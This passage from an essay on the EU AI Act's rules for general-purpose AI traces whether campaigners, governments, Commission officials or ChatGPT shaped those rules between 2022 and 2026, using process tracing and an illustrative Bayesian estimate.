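| What it regulates | AI systems that their providers intend for generally applicable functions | Trained models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks |
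| Trigger | The system may be used for a high-risk purpose | The model is general-purpose; extra duties apply if it has systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Duties | High-risk requirements, as adapted by the Commission; conformity assessment; information for customers | Documentation; information for customers; a copyright policy; a public summary of training content |
| Extra duties for the most advanced models | None | Evaluation, adversarial testing, reducing systemic risks, incident reports and cybersecurity |
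| Exemptions | Most small and medium-sized companies; providers that exclude all high-risk uses | Open-source models, from the first two duties, unless they have systemic risk |
| Who works out the details | The Commission, in an implementing act | Mainly a code of practice, which developers may follow |
| Enforcer | National authorities | The Commission, through its AI Office |

The Council's text already included two of the four duties that now apply to every developer of a general-purpose AI model: technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model. The rule on information protects intellectual property and trade secrets in much the same words as the French draft of May 2022. Negotiators added the other two duties, a copyright policy and a summary of training content, in 2023, when they were dealing with models that produced text and images for the public.

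Some of the duties for models with systemic risk also resemble older ones. The high-risk requirements in Article 4b of the Council's text included managing risks and keeping the system secure. But developers had to meet those requirements because somebody might use their system for recruitment or another listed purpose, whereas the final law imposes the duties because the model is unusually powerful. The Council's text had no compute threshold, but Parliament's negotiators proposed something similar in their April 2023 draft, under which an AI Office would keep track of "large training runs" that used computing power above a very high threshold.

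The idea of exempting open-source models also predates ChatGPT, though the Council rejected it. The Legal Affairs Committee proposed one version in September 2022, and Mozilla suggested another that November. The final law is closer to Mozilla's version, since it exempts developers only if they publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use.

Article 25 of the final law keeps a rule from Slovenia's Article 52a. A company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as the provider. If the supermarket pastes CVs straight into a language model to rank applicants, the supermarket is responsible. The original provider has to cooperate and supply information, unless it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. That exception is a much narrower version of the opt-out that France wrote in May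 2022.

### The recruitment firm under the final law

The final law helps the recruitment firm with its paperwork. The developer must tell the firm what the model can and cannot do, and describe the type and origin of the training data. This duty does not depend on an implementing act, as it might have under Article 4b. The firm is also entitled to this information when the developer is a small company, which the Council's text would have exempted.

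The law does less about faults in the model. Suppose again that the model gives women lower scores for warehouse jobs. Because recruitment is a high-risk use, Article 4b could have required the model's developer to test for this bias and correct it. The 2024 law puts no such general duty on developers of models without systemic risk. GPT-3 would be one of these, since OpenAI trained it with roughly 3 × 10^23 operations, about a thirtieth of the threshold. The recruitment firm would have to find the bias and work around it, which was Lilian Edwards's main complaint about Slovenia's text.

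A developer of a more powerful model must assess and reduce systemic risks. The December 2023 draft listed harmful bias and discrimination among the risks to consider, so the duty might cover the firm's problem if it was widespread. But the duty is about effects on society at large, and a regulator might not apply it to one fault in one kind of recruitment tool.

The Council's text could therefore have protected the job applicants better, at least on paper. No one can know how much better, because the Commission never wrote the implementing act and might have adapted the requirements until little was left.

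### Whether ChatGPT produced the rules

ChatGPT was only part of the reason for the rules. Before it came out, the governments and the Legal Affairs Committee had each concluded that developers should have duties of their own. The committee's use of France's definition suggests that the Council's work was already influencing Parliament. Spain was still building on Article 4b in the autumn of 2023.

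But ChatGPT probably did shape much of the final law. Tudorache's remark in February 2023 suggests that he did not yet expect detailed rules on generative AI, but two months later Parliament's negotiators had drafted an article on foundation models. The copyright duties, the systemic-risk category and the central enforcer all came after that. Uuk writes that ChatGPT did not reveal the gap but "made it politically impossible to ignore". This is accurate for Parliament, but the governments were not ignoring the gap in 2022.

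The separate regime for general-purpose models began in Parliament in 2023, so Uuk also overstates how continuous the rules were when he describes the French proposal of 2022 as treating "GPAI models" independently from other AI systems. The proposal did cover pre-trained models sold for customers to adapt, but the duties it imposed still depended on possible high-risk uses.

The claim that the earlier work made the final rules possible is also too strong. Parliament could have put foundation models on the agenda without the Council, because trilogues deal with anything either side has added. Ambassadors revised the Council's mandate several times during the talks, so its negotiators were not tied to what ministers had agreed in 2022.

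The earlier work probably made a deal easier. If the Council had entered the talks with Slovenia's exemption, France, Germany and Italy could have defended the agreed position of all 27 governments. Instead they had to ask for a change late in the negotiations, after the Council had accepted that developers should have binding duties. Spain could tell ambassadors that the Council and Parliament seemed to have "the same concerns and objectives" and present the new rules as a merger of their two positions.

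But the 2022 text also meant the three governments could argue that they supported regulating general-purpose AI, as long as the law regulated systems, as the Council had agreed. Without that text, they would have found it harder to oppose the rules on models without seeming to want no rules at all.

### The rules in December 2026

The duties for developers of general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks, and have a model removed from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

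The code of practice, which nearly a thousand participants helped draft, came out on 10 July 2025. By July 2026, according to Uuk, more than twenty companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that do not sign must still obey the law and show in some other way that they comply. The AI Office had more than 125 employees, and a panel of 60 independent experts could warn it about systemic risks.

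In 2026 the EU set out to amend the AI Act, ideally by 1 August. The governments negotiated, among other things, the AI Office's powers over certain AI systems, as distinct from models. According to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers*, Cyprus, which then held the presidency, first proposed requiring the Office to open proceedings whenever it had a reasonable suspicion, but its second draft let the Office choose whether to investigate. Cyprus also proposed wide rights to inspect companies' premises, documents and data. These were drafts of the Council's position, which still had to be negotiated with Parliament, and Agence Europe mentions no change to the duties on models themselves.

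The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 on high-risk systems would make the developer of an all-purpose chatbot either rule out its use in recruitment or meet the full requirements. France proposed much the same choice in May 2022. The guidelines would be stricter in one respect than Czechia's text, which would have let the Commission adapt the requirements to general-purpose AI first.

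## How well the competing explanations fit the record

Political scientists who study a single event often use process tracing. They work out what records each explanation would leave if it were true, then check whether those records exist. The method suits this case because nobody can rerun the negotiations without the Future of Life Institute (FLI), or with another government in the chair. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts evidence by how much it can prove.

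An explanation that fails a "hoop test" is ruled out. For example, if a campaigner gave a government an idea, the campaigner must have had it before the government acted. Passing the test proves little, because other people may have had the idea too. A "smoking gun" is evidence that would hardly exist unless the explanation were true, such as an email in which a French official asks FLI for wording. Finding one would almost settle the matter, but its absence weakens the explanation only a little, since most influence leaves no such email. The best evidence would confirm one explanation and eliminate the others, but evaluators rarely have it, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, and it does not exist for the AI Act.

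Council diplomats do not have to declare whom they meet, so the lack of any recorded meeting between FLI and the French representation does not count against the explanation that FLI was responsible, though it does limit how confident anyone can be in it. TASO, a British education charity, advises researchers to distinguish unavailable evidence from evidence that contradicts an explanation.

| Explanation | What must exist if it is true | What would hardly exist otherwise |
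|---|---|---|
| Outside advocacy | A public or private request for rules before France wrote its articles, and some contact with people in the Council talks | FLI's own ideas or wording in the French draft, or a drafter who credits FLI |
| Governments' own concerns | Complaints about the division of duties before the drafts changed, and a text that responds to them | Comments from early 2022 in which governments ask for duties on developers |
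| Commission officials | Support for such duties inside the Commission before 13 May 2022 | A Commission paper containing wording that France or Czechia used |

### Outside advocacy

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spoke early enough, publishing its warning six months before France put Slovenia's exemption, Article 52a, under review. FLI's web page *EU AI Act* lists even earlier activity, including comments on the Commission's White Paper and an open letter from European AI researchers, both of which came before the April 2021 proposal. This work may have given FLI useful contacts, but the Commission's proposal still had no rules for general-purpose AI.

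The evidence of access is mixed. FLI's May 2022 paper shows that FLI knew about the French review, but not that France was about to delete the article. An organisation helping the drafters would probably have known both.

The French draft contains no conclusive evidence that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) influenced it. France left out FLI's distinctive proposals and let developers opt out by excluding high-risk uses. FLI (2023) still opposed this opt-out in its recommendations for the trilogues, calling it a loophole for "the largest and most well-resourced companies in the world".

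No copied text links FLI to the French articles. Normally this would weaken the case for FLI only slightly, but it matters more here because people in these negotiations copied from each other so freely. For example, Slovenia reused phrases from other governments' comments, and France reused Slovenia's list of functions.

FLI could have influenced the negotiations without its wording appearing in the text. It could have convinced one official that the gap was serious, and that official could then have written an ordinary Council compromise, with whatever exceptions the other governments needed. This would be hard to disprove, but the documents would look much the same if FLI had had no effect, so the possibility isn't evidence that FLI deserves credit.

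### The governments' own concerns

The governments' comments of October 2021 pass the hoop test. Many governments complained about the division of duties before any draft mentioned general-purpose AI, and France answered some of these complaints in the articles it drafted.

But this concern fits Slovenia's text just as well, because Slovenia gave much the same reason for the opposite rule. A general worry about who does the work explains why the governments addressed general-purpose AI, but not why an exemption in November had become a set of duties by May.

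The missing step in this explanation is probably in the governments' comments of January 2022, which came shortly before France put Article 52a under review. If some governments asked for duties on developers, those comments would be nearly conclusive evidence, so they are the best place to start testing the explanation further.

Even then, France must have chosen a side, or judged that one side was larger, because governments disagreed about its text.

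A more cynical version of this explanation is that governments were happy to regulate developers as long as the developers were foreign. If so, a government should become less willing to regulate once it has a developer of its own. France's behaviour fits this fairly well, because it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules on foundation models once it had Mistral AI to protect. But according to Agence Europe's *France, Germany and Italy unite to oppose rules on foundation models*, the three still wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI systems and their uses, as France's 2022 text had done. France was also chairing the talks in 2022 and speaking for itself in 2023, so the two positions are not directly comparable.

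### Commission officials

The Commission had more opportunity to influence the text than any other outsider, because its officials explained the proposal article by article to the people rewriting it. But an explanation that credits those officials holds only if they wanted duties for developers before France proposed them, and the little evidence available suggests they did not. The Commission at first saw no need even to define general-purpose AI systems, and if it changed its mind only after reading the French text, it was following the governments. Its early remark is undated, however, so the explanation does not clearly fail the hoop test.

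Gabriele Mazzini, who led the team that drafted the proposal, later wrote in slides for a talk in Zurich that "use is what matters" and listed "limited scope in use cases, with flexibility" among his original aims (Mazzini, 2025). He would now limit the scope further. In an interview with Spence, *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, he recommends starting sector by sector and thinks the law might have been more manageable with a few very clear high-risk uses.

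Given these views, Mazzini is unlikely to have written France's Article 4b, which would have covered almost any large language model because of what people might do with it. But he described his aims after leaving the Commission, unhappy with the final law, so he had a reason to distinguish his own design sharply from what others added. He was also only one official, and a colleague who disagreed with him could have encouraged the French drafters.

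The record sometimes shows that the Commission supplied wording, as when Czechia credited the Commission's non-paper. No similar evidence connects the Commission to the duties France proposed or to Czechia's proposal for an implementing act. The implementing act is more likely than the duties to have come from the Commission, but Czechia had its own reasons to propose it.

The main reason for doubt is that a Commission official can informally suggest a solution and let the presidency present it as its own. A presidency would have good reason to do so, since governments might distrust a proposal that gave the Commission new powers if they knew the Commission had written it.

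### Explanations that work together

In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier cites the political scientist Sherry Zaks, who argues that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. In this case, the governments' concerns explain why general-purpose AI was on the agenda, but not why France chose duties. An argument from outside might explain that choice.

Suppose an official in a national ministry already worried that small companies at home would bear the cost of the law, and then heard from FLI, or from the responsible AI organisation ALLAI, that a small company cannot document or repair a model that somebody else trained. The official would then have seen Slovenia's exemption as a threat to those companies, and might have asked France to change it. In that case, the advocates would have changed how the government acted on an existing concern.

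If this happened, government papers from early 2022 should contain arguments that advocates had been making and governments had not. The French cover note instead repeats the governments' own argument about sharing responsibility and leaves out FLI's argument about flaws spreading.

The combined story is plausible, but partly because it is hard to contradict. TASO warns against "'just so' stories that explain away anomalies one at a time". If the claim changes from FLI writing the policy to FLI influencing an unnamed official, the new claim needs its own evidence. An official's email forwarding FLI's paper to a colleague who worked on the government's comments would be good initial evidence.

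New AI products may also have persuaded people. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis written just after the December 2023 deal, takes this view, tracing the debate to the shift towards foundation models and a growing awareness of risks that begin with the model's developer. There were plenty of new products. GitHub previewed Copilot, a programming assistant built on an OpenAI model, in June 2021. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anybody could download, that August.

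But none of these releases lines up well with a change in the drafts. DALL-E 2 came out about five weeks before the French text, when France had already been reviewing Article 52a for nearly two months. Stable Diffusion came out a month before Czechia's September draft, which postponed the requirements for developers. Estonia named GPT-3 in its comments, and that model was already more than a year old. The newer products probably made it easier to believe that the problem would grow, and they may have helped France's case in meetings, but officials already had a good enough example in GPT-3.

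### What participants and researchers have said since

Several later accounts get the order of events wrong. Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in November 2023 that the governments had proposed requirements for general-purpose AI "just after the launch of ChatGPT", but only the formal vote came after the launch. In 2026, *A view from Brussels*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, still said that ChatGPT had prompted the inclusion of general-purpose AI. A more accurate commentary, published by the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc a couple of months after ChatGPT's release, noted that the text already defined general-purpose AI and left the Commission to work out how the high-risk rules would apply.

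Mazzini told a Taiwanese magazine that the law would have had no chapter on general-purpose AI models if ChatGPT had not come out, according to TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act*. He was talking about the chapter on models in the final law, not the Council's 2022 rules on systems, so the remark supports the popular story less than it first seems to.

His other recollection fits the Council's dates almost exactly. He told the Swiss newspaper NZZ in September 2025 that the Council was a week from finalising its draft when ChatGPT appeared, according to a summary of the interview in Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. He also said he now doubted whether AI technology should be regulated at all. Describing the rules on models as a rushed addition helps him make that case, but it leaves out the governments' earlier, unrushed decision to put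 duties on developers.

Mazzini told Spence that the risk of companies leaving Europe came up "more in passing than in strategy" while the law was being developed. This counts slightly against the idea that governments were mainly thinking about their own AI industries, although a government can worry about American competitors without expecting its own companies to leave.

Uuk has the opposite interest. According to his author biography, he "contributed to shaping the general-purpose AI and systemic risk provisions", so he benefits if readers think FLI mattered. Yet in the article, he writes only that FLI "and other stakeholders" gave a warning in 2021, and attributes the changes that followed to the Slovenian and French presidencies. That is a more modest claim than FLI's 2022 headline that France backed FLI. His restraint is some evidence against a large role for FLI, but he was arguing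 that EU institutions had adapted well, and crediting a lobby group with leading them to the answer would not have helped that argument.

The most systematic account is Wang's undergraduate thesis from Peking University, *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (2025). It uses process tracing to explain why the EU weakened its rules in the second half of 2023. Wang attributes the change to smaller European developers, mainly Mistral AI and the German company Aleph Alpha, which won over their own governments. Mistral had only three recorded meetings with members of Parliament that year, so counting meetings would have missed most of its influence.

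This cannot explain why general-purpose AI entered the law, because Mistral did not exist in 2022. Wang begins the detailed tracing in June 2022 and takes the French text as evidence that the Council strongly wanted to regulate new technology, but this does not explain why the Council wanted to. The thesis does show how a small organisation can influence the Council without appearing in any register. FLI could have tried the same route, but as an American non-profit it had no home government in the Council and no European jobs to offer a government.

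Wang also attributes Czechia's postponement of the requirements to pressure from companies, but three of the main pieces of evidence, from the software group BSA, Czech industry and BusinessEurope, came after Czechia had sent out its September draft. The thesis even dates a Google executive's objection to the French proposal to April 2022, before France had published it. Google's talks with the Commission in June and July were early enough to have influenced the draft. According to Wang, Google said in June that it would accept duties to keep technical documentation and be transparent with its customers, so its private position was less hostile than industry's public statements.

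Wang, who has no obvious stake in who gets the credit, says the postponement also avoided a deadlock between governments, a reason that does not depend on lobbying. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* gives the same explanation, citing "increasingly diverging views" among member states. It does not name the governments, but the Council minutes from earlier in the year confirm that they disagreed.

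In *The AI Act and the EU's digital competitiveness*, Zenner introduces himself as head of office to Axel Voss, who drafted the Legal Affairs Committee's opinion. He is well placed to explain why that committee followed France, but less so to explain why France acted. The best witnesses would be the Slovenian and French officials who wrote the drafts, though even they would have some reason to credit their own presidencies.

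### Putting a number on FLI's effect

A funder deciding whether to support a similar campaign needs an estimate of how likely it is that FLI made the difference, but public estimates are hard to find. One reader commented on the LessWrong forum post *EU policymakers reach an agreement on the AI Act* that it is "difficult to know the impact of any given public comms campaign". The reader still thought that many people working on AI policy might achieve more through advocacy than through research.

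Collier's addendum recommends Bayesian methods, in which a researcher asks how much more likely the evidence would be if an explanation were true, rather than whether the explanation passes or fails a test. The numbers below are invented, but they show which kinds of evidence should change a funder's mind.

Suppose the funder initially thinks there is a 20 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that the governments would not have put duties on developers without FLI. FLI must have spoken up early if it was decisive, but it would quite likely have done so even if it was not, say with a probability of 80 per cent. Its early warning therefore multiplies the odds by 1/0.8, or 1.25, and raises the chance to only about 24 per cent.

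Next, the funder considers the French draft, which contains none of FLI's distinctive proposals. The funder might put the chance of that omission at 40 per cent if FLI was decisive and 80 per cent if it was not. This would halve the odds that FLI was decisive, lowering the probability to about 14 per cent. If a French official then produced an email asking FLI for advice on Article 4b, and such an email was 20 times as likely if FLI was decisive as if it was not, the probability would rise to about 76 per cent.

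Choosing different numbers could change the answer. But FLI's early involvement is only weak evidence that its campaign had an effect, unless one thinks that campaigners rarely speak up without effect. Most of what FLI has published about its campaign is evidence of the same weak kind.

A one in seven chance of having changed the law could still have been worth paying for if the law mattered enough and the campaign was cheap. But the funder would have to consider how much the change was worth, because the Council's text left the most important decisions to the Commission and never became law in that form.

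### If FLI had not campaigned

Without FLI, the text that ministers adopted in December 2022 would probably still have put duties on developers. There would still have been Estonia's comment about GPT-3, Spain's definition, and the complaints about the division of duties. ALLAI, Mozilla and Lilian Edwards would have had their own reasons to criticise an exemption. Slovenia had enough material to write Article 52a without FLI, and France had enough to reconsider it.

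This argument is weakest for the period between mid-February and 13 May 2022. France could have tidied up the exemption and kept it, and the public documents do not show why it chose to impose duties instead. If FLI made a decisive difference, it probably did so then. Without FLI, France might also have written something milder, such as only a duty to share information with customers.

The timing would hardly have changed, because Czechia wanted agreement on the whole law by December. General-purpose AI would probably have stayed in the text in some form, though the duties are less likely to have been as broad.

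### If another government had held the presidency

A Council presidency other than France's in the first half of 2022 is the change most likely to have produced a different text. The order of presidencies is fixed years in advance, so this means imagining that Slovenia stayed on for another six months or that Czechia took over in January.

If Slovenia had stayed in the chair, the exemption could easily have survived until the summer. Some governments did not want the law to cover general-purpose AI, and a chair that agreed with them could have kept Article 52a in the draft while critics of the exemption looked for allies. Slovenia might have offered those critics a compromise by making the recital's request for cooperation a binding duty.

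Czechia is harder to predict. Its early doubts about the high-risk rules give little reason to think it would have extended them to language models on its own initiative. But when it inherited the French articles, it kept the principle and made the opt-out stricter. A government holding the presidency wants an agreement, and this may matter more than the comments it wrote a year earlier.

With another government in France's place, the details would almost certainly have been different. The exemption for small companies, the opt-out and the definition based on what a provider intends all came from France and survived in some form until December. Another government might have defined these systems by what they can do, as Slovenia did, or by their foreseeable uses, as Estonia wanted.

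There might also have been a delay, because Czechia would have had a fifth major dispute to settle before December if it had inherited the exemption in July with critics still attacking it. It could have settled the dispute by leaving the whole question to the Commission. Parliament's two lead negotiators had already rejected an exemption in April, so the governments would have had to defend one in the trilogues, and some might have preferred to give it up earlier. Given all this, the chance of binding duties in the December text was probably no better than slightly above even.

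### If OpenAI had not released ChatGPT

Without ChatGPT, ministers would have adopted the same text on the same day in December, because the ambassadors had already approved the articles on general-purpose AI. At most, ChatGPT could have discouraged a minister from trying to weaken those articles at the last moment, but there is no sign that any minister wanted to. This is the only one of the three cases where the answer is almost certain. The final law, however, might have lacked much of what Parliament added in 2023.

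An earlier release of ChatGPT would have disrupted the negotiations more. If OpenAI had released it in June 2022, ministers would have been asked about it at home while Czechia was redrafting Article 4b. They might have found it hard to say that the Commission would work out the rules within 18 months. Some would probably have demanded stricter duties and others lighter ones, and Czechia might not have had an agreement by December.
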